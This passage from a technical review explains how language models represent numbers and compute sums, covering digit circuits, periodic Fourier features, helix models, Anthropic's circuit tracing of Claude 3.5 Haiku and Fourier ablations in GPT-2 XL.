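They also concede that the digit circles may be one of several codes in the same state, which the evidence for logarithmic spacing in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B makes likely. Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but secondary to size. However, his comparison measured how many digits a number has, which is the same for 375 and 912 even though they differ in every digit. A code can also contribute little to the distances between states and still be easy to read, so his result isn't evidence against the circles.

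### Circuits for each digit of the answer

Levy and Geva used probes to read the numbers in the prompt. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues looked at whether models also compute the digits of an answer separately. They studied neurons, the units in the part of each layer after attention.

To find the neurons involved in the units digit, they grouped 1,000 additions by the digits in the units column, so 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 were in the same group because both add 7 and 1. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score, which is high if its activation differs a lot between groups and little within them. The neurons above a threshold formed the circuit for the units digit. They repeated this for the tens and hundreds digits and for 1,000 subtractions. All the problems used three-digit numbers and had no carries.

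They tested the circuits by swapping activations between problems. Llama 3 8B answers 347 + 231 with 578. If its units circuit receives the activations from 261 + 512, which equals 773, the answer should become 573, with only the last digit changed. The table shows how often the answer changed to exactly the intended number, over 200 pairs of problems for each operation.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
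|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| OLMo 2 7B | addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |

All three models output a three-digit answer as a single token, so tokenization does not require them to compute it digit by digit. The rates are mostly well above those of Levy and Geva, although the edits differ in kind and the table uses the threshold that worked best for each circuit. The effect was much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model.

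The circuits are large and only partly separate. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of the addition circuits. Exchanging the units circuit raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but also raised the probability of an answer with both the tens and the units from the other problem by 11 points.

Baeumel and colleagues also tested whether the units circuit passes a carry to the tens. While Llama 3 8B computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the circuit's activations with those from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries 1 into the tens. The answer would become 572 if the circuit supplied only the units digit, or 582 if it also supplied the carry. The probability of 572 rose far more than that of 582, so the model probably computes carries elsewhere.

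Gemma 2 9B, which generates numbers one digit at a time, showed a different pattern. Just before the first digit, the researchers found a large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit in only a few layers and no units circuit. They suggest that the model computes the digit it is about to generate and uses the next one only in case of a carry.

Some individual neurons also fit the idea of digit circuits. One neuron in Llama 3 8B's hundreds circuit responds to answers from 900 to 999. These are all the three-digit numbers with a hundreds digit of 9, so for three-digit numbers, a code for the leading digit is also a rough code for size.

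### Digit directions that rotate

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) examined how Llama 3 8B represents the digits of a sum shortly before it writes the answer. Yan copied the state at the last token of one addition into another addition. This never transferred the answer up to about layer 16, but it did so essentially every time in later layers, which shows that the last position holds the whole answer in those layers.

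Yan then computed a direction for each value of a digit by taking the average state for sums with that value and subtracting the average state for sums with other values. To change an answer from 423 to 453, the edit subtracts the direction for a tens digit of 2 and adds the one for 5. Both directions come from sums with a hundreds digit of 4, because the direction for a digit depends on the next higher digit.

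This dependence grows with depth. Yan compared the directions for the same units-column total, such as 7 + 5 = 12, between problems with different tens columns. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.94 at layer 17 and 0.41 at layer 28. For tens-column totals, the average fell from 0.87 to 0.68.

When the neighbouring digit changes, the directions rotate together and keep their arrangement relative to each other. For any two contexts, a single rotation was enough to line up the whole set, with an average similarity of at least 0.99 at every layer from 17 to 28. Yan fitted and scored the rotation on the same directions, so some of this agreement is to be expected.

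The edits provide a stronger test. Directions learned in one context mostly failed in another, but after the rotation they worked nearly as well as directions learned in the new context. Random rotations and rotations meant for a different context did not help. The edits also worked with two of three rewordings of the prompt but did much worse with the third. Yan's results cover one model and three-digit addition, and Yan says they need to be replicated in other models.

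If these findings hold up, the digits of an answer are separate only in a limited sense. Yan's method can change the tens digit without disturbing the others, but the edit must be adjusted for the hundreds digit. Levy and Geva read digits without this adjustment, but they probed the number's own position, not the place where the model assembles an answer.

### Digit codes and string codes

A model could also treat a number as a string of characters, like the letters of a word. A digit code instead ties each digit to a place, such as the tens. Writing a 0 after 375 adds only one character to the string but moves every existing digit to a new place. A string code also ignores the numerical order of digits, so 385 and 325 are equally close to 375. On the digit code's circle for the tens digit, 8 is next to 7 and 2 is opposite it.

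Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, how similar two numbers are on a scale from 0 to 1. They covered all pairs from 0 to 999 and tried to predict the ratings from two distances. The edit distance is the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. For the numerical distance they used

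d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

with a small correction for zero. This is simply 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The numbers 275 and 376 both have an edit distance of 1 from 375, but their numerical distances from it are 0.27 and 0.003.

On average, numerical distance and edit distance together explained 73% of the variation in the ratings. Numerical distance alone explained 61%, and edit distance alone explained 21%. When the prompt used programming notation to mark the numbers as whole numbers, as in int(375), the share explained by edit distance fell to 16%. When it marked them as strings, as in str(375), that share rose to 31% and the share explained by numerical distance fell to 41%.

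Marjieh and colleagues then trained linear probes on the state of Llama 3.1 8B just before it gave its rating. The output of the probe for numerical distance correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The probe for edit distance was less accurate and less specific. Its output correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance. Some overlap is unavoidable because numbers close in value often share their first digits.

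In another test, the models had to choose a test tube for a user who needed a concentration of 785 parts per million and had tubes with 685 and 791. The number 791 is closer in value, but 685 shares more digits with 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of such cases, Llama 3.1 70B in 11% and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose to 47%. Random choices would be wrong half the time, so the 47% may reflect near-random choices more than a preference for similar strings.

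Embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search, show a similar tendency. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found only five models, of those it tested, whose similarities followed numerical distance more closely than either character overlap or token overlap.

These results are compatible with digit circles. The edit distance between two three-digit numbers is roughly the number of digits that differ, so a digit code would produce much of the same pattern. Levy and Geva trained their probes only on numerals, but at layer 14 of Llama 3 8B the probes also correctly read 69% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty". A pure string code cannot easily explain this, because a word like "twenty-two" has no characters in common with 22.

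### Digits in human memory

Psychologists have similarly used recall errors to find out whether people remember a number as an approximate size or digit by digit. People tend to recall the first digit best, and earlier researchers took this as evidence that people store an approximate size. *Encoding of Numerical Information in Memory* (Eriksson and Lindskog, 2017) tested that view on 1,080 adults in two studies. Each participant read a story containing one three-digit number and had to recall the number about five minutes later.

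In the first study, the errors had a standard deviation of 255. If they came from normally distributed noise around a stored size, only 0.16% of participants should have recalled the number exactly, but 38% did. This rules out noise that is equally strong for everyone, though a mix of people who remembered a precise size and people who guessed could produce the same result.

Noise large enough to make the hundreds digit wrong should leave the tens digit right only by chance, about 11% of the time. Yet in both studies, when participants got the hundreds digit wrong and gave a non-zero tens digit, the tens digit was right 38% of the time. For the same reason, Llama 3 8B's errors in multiples of 10 are evidence against a single noisy value. Data on the memory of 127 second-graders, which Eriksson and Lindskog reanalysed, gave less support, because the tens digit was right in only 12% of the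 cases where the hundreds digit was wrong and the tens digit non-zero, close to chance.

In their account, people who forget a digit guess it, so the wrong digit is unrelated to the right one. Noise in a circular code should instead turn a 7 into a 6 or an 8 more often than into a 2. Researchers can check for this pattern in models' wrong answers.

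## How models represent remainders such as the last digit

The circle that Levy and Geva used to read the last digit is an example of a periodic feature, a part of a representation that repeats at a fixed interval as the number grows. For a number n and an interval T, called the period, the feature has two coordinates:

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

Periodic features represent a number n as a point on a circle at an angle of 360° × n/T, where T is the period. Numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by T share a point, so the feature encodes that remainder. Researchers also call them Fourier features, after the mathematics of breaking a pattern into waves.

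### One number on several circles

At period 10, each unit moves the point by 36°. Counting up to 375 takes it round the circle 37.5 times, and the extra half turn leaves it at 180°. At period 100, the point makes 3.75 turns for the same number and ends at 270°, and at period 1000 it makes 0.375 of a turn and ends at 135°.

An error of 18° is a twentieth of a turn on any circle, but its cost in units depends on the period:

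| Period | Angle for 375 | Cost of an 18° error | What the angle still shows about 375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180° | 0.5 units | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 270° | 5 units | its last two digits are between 70 and 80 |
| 1000 | 135° | 50 units | it is between 325 and 425 |

Together, the three circles identify 375 among the numbers from 0 to 999 despite the errors. Without the circle for period 10, any number from 370 to 380 would fit. Without the circle for period 100, the candidates would be 325, 335 and so on up to 425. Without the circle for period 1000, they would be 75, 175 and so on up to 975. Losing one circle therefore removes only a particular part of the number.

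Levy and Geva's circle for the tens digit puts all the numbers from 370 to 379 at 252°, while on the circle for period 100 their angle rises steadily from 252° to 284.4°. At period 2, the circle shrinks to a line, because the sine is zero for every whole number and the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. A single direction is then enough to encode parity, which fits the finding in *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) that models reliably encode it as a linear direction.

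### Finding the periods

To find out which periods a model uses, researchers line up its vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on and apply a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a wave of each period runs through the series. With e(n) for the vector of the number n, and N numbers in all, the component at period T is

F = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πin/T)

where i is the imaginary unit. The squared length of F is the power at that period, and a spike is a period with much more power than its neighbours. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of several language models.

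Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found the same three periods in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They analysed its states after the first layer for the numbers 0 to 360. The method can be sensitive to small changes in the set of numbers. The spike at period 2 appeared with 360 numbers but vanished when they added one more. They kept the period because their later interventions suggested that the model uses it.

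### The helix

The states also had a component that rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99 and then jumped at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore combined a line with several circles. They model the state for a number a as

h(a) = C · B(a)

where B(a) is a list of nine values, namely a itself and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which they fitted by linear regression, places these values in the hidden state. A line and one circle would form an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase on which the height gives the size of the number and the angle gives its remainder. With four circles, the researchers call the shape a generalized helix.

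On all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. To see whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on sums such as 12 + 45 and replaced the state at the first number with the helix's approximation of the state for another number, such as 37. They then measured how much this raised the model's score for the new answer, 82. For comparison, they also inserted the actual state for 37 and three other approximations of it: the circles without the line, the nine main directions found by PCA, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the average rise at the best layer for addition and five other tasks.

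| Task | Actual state | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| remainder of a by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

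For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the actual state, more than PCA with the same number of dimensions. The line contributed little, partly because the numbers ran only from 0 to 99. In that range, the circle with period 100 already gives each number's approximate size, so the line is nearly redundant. The helix did worse than PCA in three other tasks, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the states may contain structure the helix misses. In the division task, the polynomial did as well as the helix, perhaps because a rounded result depends mostly on size.

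Two controls make it unlikely that the helix fits merely because it is flexible. It still outperformed PCA on numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect on the answers. When the researchers removed the helix's dimensions from the state, addition got worse by about as much as when they removed the whole state.

A helix may only approximate the shape. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied the same three models on two-digit addition and multiplication. They compared how well six shapes explained the models' states at the equals sign, with a penalty for unused flexibility. In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best shape was either a helix whose radius changes with the number or a torus, which combines two circles. They regard this as a refinement of the helix.

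### The Clock algorithm

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 37 + 45, the angles at period 10 are 252° and 180°. They add up to 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the angle for 2. At period 100, the angles are 133.2° and 162°, which add up to 295.2°, the angle for 82. This method needs no separate carry, because the angle at period 100 depends on both digits. But 82 and 182 have the same angle at period 100, so the hundreds digit has to come from the line or from a longer wave.

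Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by combining their helices, a method they call the Clock algorithm. Neel Nanda and colleagues had described it in 2023 in a small model trained only on modular addition (addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number, like hours on a clock). In GPT-J, attention copies the two numbers' helices to the last position, and later layers combine them into a helix for the sum and turn that into an answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum approximated the state at the last position better than 27 PCA directions did.

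The evidence for the combining step itself is weaker. A model could add angles with the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

and the matching one for the sine, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in GPT-J. They also found that the helix for the sum explained the states of Llama 3.1 8B less well than those of the other two models, and consider it likely that Llama uses a modified method. What they show is that GPT-J has periodic features of the two numbers before the calculation and of the sum after it, which is compatible with the Clock algorithm but also with other ways of getting from one to the other.

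Later work supports the role of periodic features in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the sine and cosine of a sum at every period from 1 to 150. The probes were reliable at periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the researchers changed the angles in the model's state to those of a different sum, its answers shifted towards that sum. But they had to make the circles traced by the sine and cosine values ten times larger than normal, and they suggest that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

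Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models add on circles rather than on a line because circles tolerate errors better, the same advantage that Levy and Geva had claimed for digits. They fitted a line to GPT-J's states for 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Over this range, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6 units for each number, which is too large to get the last digit right reliably.

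### Spikes without readable remainders

A Fourier spike does not guarantee that a probe can read the remainder. *Convergent Evolution* found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system it examined. These included transformers (the attention-based design of most language models) from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models with other designs such as Mamba, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. Even the counts of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

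To compare designs, the researchers trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They trained linear probes to predict remainders from the embeddings of 0 to 999 and scored the probes with Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the remainder after division by 10, the transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, scored 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored at chance for every remainder, even though its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. The number frequencies also scored at chance.

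The researchers then altered the training text to see what a transformer needs in order to learn the last digit. The spikes survived every change, but the probe scores did not:

| Training text | κ for the remainder by 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in view of one another | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No number in view of another | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
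| Sequences of numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, with frequencies unchanged | about 0 |

So frequencies alone can produce the spikes. To organize numbers by their last digit, the model also needs to learn from the words and other numbers near each one. Training matters too, since the same transformer scored only 72.1 on the original text with a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters).

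### Why a strong wave can be unreadable

*Convergent Evolution* explains the gap with a theorem. It sorts the numbers into T classes by their remainder r and compares two kinds of variation. With μ_r for the average vector of class r and μ for the average of all the vectors, these are

S_B = (1/T) · Σ (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ

S_W = (1/N) · Σ (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ

The first sum runs over the classes, and the second runs over all the numbers, comparing each with the average of its own class. S_B describes how far apart the class averages are, and S_W describes how much numbers within a class differ. When the classes are last digits, 5, 375 and 905 share a class, so S_W includes everything that distinguishes them, and a code for size counts as noise.

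Let Φ be the total power at period T and its harmonics, the waves that repeat a whole number of times within T. For period 10, the harmonics include periods 5 and 2. The researchers prove that the total variance in S_B is exactly Φ/N. A Fourier spectrum therefore measures how far apart the class averages are, but does not show whether the classes overlap.

By the theorem, if Φ is zero, all the class averages coincide and no linear probe can read the remainder better than chance. But for any value of Φ, however large, there are embeddings with at least that much power from which no linear probe can read the remainder more than marginally better than chance.

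The proof uses an embedding with a single value. Write n as 10m + r, so that 375 has m = 37 and r = 5, and let

e(n) = A · r + B · m

If A is 1 and B is 0.001, then 375 has the value 5.037. Every number from 0 to 999 that ends in 5 has a value between 5 and 5.099, well away from the other classes, so a linear probe can identify every last digit. If B is 100 instead, 374, 375 and 376 have the values 3704, 3705 and 3706. The numbers that end in 5 are now spread along the whole line, with numbers that end in other digits between them. A linear probe for ten classes can only divide the line into ten intervals, so it can classify at most 10.9% of the numbers from 0 to 999 correctly. Φ is the same in both cases because B shifts all the class averages by the same amount.

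Real embeddings have many dimensions, and a probe can look for a direction v in which the classes are well separated. The best it can achieve depends on the largest value of

(vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v)

For the LSTM, this value at period 10 was about a hundred times smaller than for the transformer. The LSTM's within-class variation was very uneven across directions and obscured the periodic signal. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, made the variation more even, and the LSTM's κ rose from chance to 85 for parity and 39 for the last digit.

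### Which remainders models encode

Linear probes can recover some remainders almost perfectly from large pretrained models, and others hardly at all. The table gives κ for probes on the embeddings of single-token numbers. A negative κ is slightly worse than guessing.

| Model | By 2 | By 10 | By 4 | By 3 | By 7 | By 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99.4 | 99.9 | 64.5 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
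| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

The last digit alone determines the remainders by 2, 5 and 10, and the last two digits determine the remainder by 4. The remainders by 3, 7 and 9 depend on every digit, so it is unsurprising that they are harder to read. Some models do encode the remainder by 3, however, and DeepSeek-V3 encodes all three.

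Several remainders together can narrow down a number much more than any one of them. For example, 375 leaves remainders of 0, 3 and 0 when divided by 3, 4 and 5, which together imply that it leaves 15 when divided by 60. Only 17 numbers below 1,000 leave that remainder, and they are 60 apart, so a size estimate within about 8% would be enough to identify 375. In DeepSeek-V3, the remainders by 5, 7, 8 and 9 would identify any number below 2,520 without a size estimate, because no two numbers in that range share all four.

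To test a version of Levy and Geva's idea that the base comes from the training text, *Convergent Evolution* trained small models only on six-digit addition in different bases. In base 10, probes perfectly recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they recovered the remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, they did no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to 16 not being a product of smaller numbers with no common factor, as 10 and 15 are. This explanation is plausible but rests on only three bases.

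### Probes made of waves

A probe for remainders gives one part of a number at a time. Kadlčík and colleagues built their wave-based probe to identify the whole number. An ordinary classifier with a separate set of weights for each number could not do this for numbers it was not trained on, since a model has only one embedding for 375 and the classifier would never have seen an example of that class. Their probe instead gives each candidate number n a score:

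score(n) = (W_out · s(n)) · (W_in · x)

Here x is the embedding and s(n) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of n at many frequencies. The learned matrices W_in and W_out turn x and s(n) into lists of 100 values each, and the score is their dot product. The probe chooses the number with the highest score. Because s(n) follows the same formula for every number, the probe can score 375 correctly even if its embedding was not in the training data. A wave of period 10 raises the scores of all numbers that end in 5, and longer waves raise the scores of numbers of about the right size.

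Kadlčík and colleagues divided the numbers from 0 to 999 into 20 groups and tested the probe on each group after training it on the others. The probe had to choose among all 1,000 numbers, so guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. On the smallest Llama 3 model, with about 1 billion parameters, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, an accuracy of 99.6%. When the researchers shuffled the embeddings or replaced them with random vectors, accuracy fell to zero, so the probe was not succeeding just because it could fit any set of vectors.

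Štefánik and colleagues made the probe stricter and applied it to hidden states in ordinary text. Their version allows each feature only one wave, whose amplitude a, frequency f and phase φ it learns from the data:

score(n) = Σ aₖ · sin(fₖ · n + φₖ) · (W_in · x)ₖ

The sum runs over the features k. The study used about 700,000 passages from sources such as recipes, legal documents, word problems and medical codes, and tested the probes on numbers that did not occur in the training passages. Both wave-based probes identified the exact number more than 90% of the time in most cases, and more than 80% in nearly all, across the layers of six models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. Most of the lower scores came from the first and last layers, where the models spread the information over many more features.

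In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text. This is a reason to be cautious about the helix, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted only to fixed prompts. For the probes, the choice of layer mattered little between the first and the last. A probe trained on all the other layers was close to 100% accurate on a held-out middle layer.

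### Complete and incomplete codes

In most of these models, the embedding of a single-token number encodes the number in full, since a rule fitted to some numbers fully recovers the others. Each wave gives only part of the number, but the waves together identify it. A linear probe can't read the remainder after division by 7 from Llama 3 8B, but a probe that identifies a number as 375 also determines that remainder, which is 4.

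This conclusion covers a favourable case, in which the model receives 375 as a single token and its layers only have to preserve the number. Models that read one digit at a time have no embedding for 375, and even Llama 3 has to combine several tokens for longer numbers. For a sum, the model has to compute any component it represents, and it may compute only those that the task requires.

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B seems to encode only the last two digits of a sum when it calculates with months. When asked which month is six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. The researchers copied the part of the model's state that carries this sum into ordinary addition prompts. The model then tended to answer 14, but the probability of 114 also rose and sometimes exceeded that of 14. The two numbers have the same angle on the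 circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, because these periods all divide 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds because sums of months never reach 100.

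## How a rough size and a last digit combine into an answer

If a sum ends in 5, it could be 5, 15, 25 and so on, and a rough size narrows it only to a range of neighbouring numbers. Together, the two can determine the sum exactly if the size estimate is accurate enough. Several groups have found signs that language models add this way, but they describe the mechanism differently.

### How accurate the estimate has to be

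Let s be the correct sum, r its remainder after division by m, and E an estimate of s. Any other number t that leaves the same remainder is at least m away from s. If the estimate errs by less than m/2, then

|t − E| ≥ |t − s| − |s − E| > m − m/2 = m/2

So s is the only number with remainder r that lies within m/2 of the estimate. To find it, a model can take the number with the right remainder that is closest to E:

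answer = r + m · round((E − r) / m)

For 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 give 5 + 10 · round(8.7) = 95. An estimate of 89 gives 5 + 10 · round(8.4) = 85, which is wrong by exactly 10. In general, if the estimate errs by e and the remainder is right, the answer errs by

m · round(e / m)

which is always a multiple of m. A wrong remainder has a different effect. The answer still lies within m/2 of the estimate, so with a good estimate the error stays small.

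| Estimate for 36 + 59 | Last digit | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| 99 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| 89 | 5 | 85 | −10 |
| 112 | 5 | 115 | +20 |
| 92 | 4 | 94 | −1 |
| 92 | 8 | 88 | −7 |

The estimate replaces the carry here. Adding the columns of 36 + 59 without carrying gives 8 tens and a last digit of 5, or 85, so the estimate is needed to choose between 85 and 95. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten is not accurate enough, because it gives 40 + 60 = 100, which is halfway between 95 and 105.

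The estimate can be off by only a fixed number of units, so its relative error must shrink as sums grow. With the last digit known, the estimate can be off by about 5% for a sum of 95 but only 0.5% for a sum of 950. If a model estimated sums with the 2.3% median error that Yuchi and colleagues found on fixed prompts, a typical estimate would be close enough for sums up to about 217. With the last two digits known, the limit would be about 2,170.

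### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku splits addition in roughly this way. The company's researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the model's neurons compute. The transcoder uses up to 30 million units called features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. This let the researchers graph which features contribute to an answer. To find out what a feature responds to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99.

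For 36 + 59, one pathway in the graph handles size. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates one for sums near 92. In the other pathway, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding numbers with those endings, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The two pathways meet in features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer. A more detailed version of the graph splits the size pathway into a coarse pathway and a finer one.

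The features for pairs, which Anthropic compares to entries in a lookup table, are there for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of a part that depends on the first number and a part that depends on the second:

f(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + c

It follows that f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4). A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This means no single feature can detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers, so the model needs an intermediate step.

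To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of groups of features and observed how the other features changed. Reversing the features for a final 6 or 9 suppressed the last-digit pathway and left the size pathway mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size did the opposite. When the researchers reversed the final-6 features, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the units column. But when they reversed the final-9 features, it answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers.

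Taken literally, an estimate of 92 with a last digit of 8 should give 88, not 98. The rule yields both 98 and 91 only if the estimate lies between 93 and 96. Such an estimate is plausible, because people gave the label "near 92" to a feature that is active over a range of sums, and other features also contribute to the size. The interventions are better evidence that size and last digit are separate than they are for any particular value of the estimate.

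The same features are also active outside explicit arithmetic. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995, the year of the volume. Replacing this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

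When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph for its answer showed the same features as before, with no sign of that procedure. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that gives it no knowledge of its own steps. The description is partly right, since the model does look up 6 + 9, but it omits the estimate.

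### Gaps in the tracing method

The graph describes the transcoder, which only approximates the model. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to reproduce about 22% of the neurons' output by Anthropic's measure, and the graph shows this remainder as unexplained error terms. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain how the model selects which positions to copy from. The graph shows only active features, so it can miss cases where one feature matters because it keeps another inactive. The researchers grouped and named the features by hand.

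Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, tested the method in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* on a task whose mechanism was already partly known. GPT-2 Small had to continue sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. The transcoder's features included some that promote large numbers and, unexpectedly, some for odd and even numbers. But the most influential feature for one likely answer promoted much the same years whatever the starting year, and could favour 62 even when the starting year ended in 90.

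The mismatch may arise partly because Goodfire selected features using a single sentence, while the earlier study used many. It may also mean that a transcoder divides a computation into different parts than the model's neurons do. Likewise, the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be a valid description of what it computes without being the units it computes with.

### Size and remainder in GPT-2 XL

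Nine months before Anthropic's report, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* described a similar division in GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The researchers trained it further on additions of two numbers up to 260, such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it got 99.74% of unseen problems right. They then applied the model's output step to its intermediate state after each layer, which shows what it would answer if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

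They also examined what each layer's attention and MLP (the part that contains the neurons) add to the scores of possible answers. Some components raised the scores of all numbers near 108, the correct answer, and others raised the scores of all numbers with the right remainder. The MLP in layer 33, for example, favoured even numbers. In terms of waves, a slow wave with a period of 520 has a broad peak, which the model can place near 108 but not exactly on it. Fast waves with periods of 10 or less then separate 108 from its neighbours. The five strongest waves in the final scores were enough to single out 108.

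To test whether the model needs both kinds, the researchers filtered out either the slow waves or the fast ones, with the boundary at a period of about 10:

| Filtered component | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

They conclude that the MLPs mainly approximate the size and that attention mainly computes the remainder. But the last row shows that these roles overlap. Removing the fast waves from the MLPs has little effect on its own, but it lowers accuracy by another 51 percentage points when the fast waves are also removed from attention, so the MLPs must also carry information about the remainder. By the same reasoning, attention carries some information about the size.

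The errors fit the rule closely. Without slow waves in the MLPs, answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, as expected when the last digit is right but the estimate is wrong. Without fast waves in attention, the errors were smaller than 6, which is consistent with the rule's maximum error of 5 when the estimate is accurate and only the last digit is wrong.

The ability to compute remainders came from the model's original training on text. A copy of GPT-2 XL trained only on addition reached 94.44% accuracy, but it showed no fast waves and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 Small reached 53.95% when trained on addition from scratch. It reached 100% in all five runs when its number embeddings were taken from a pretrained model and kept fixed.

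The detailed ablations cover one model that the researchers trained specially for the task. The researchers also found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which had no such training but were each given four worked examples. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, and Phi-2's in 73%.

### Many narrow rules

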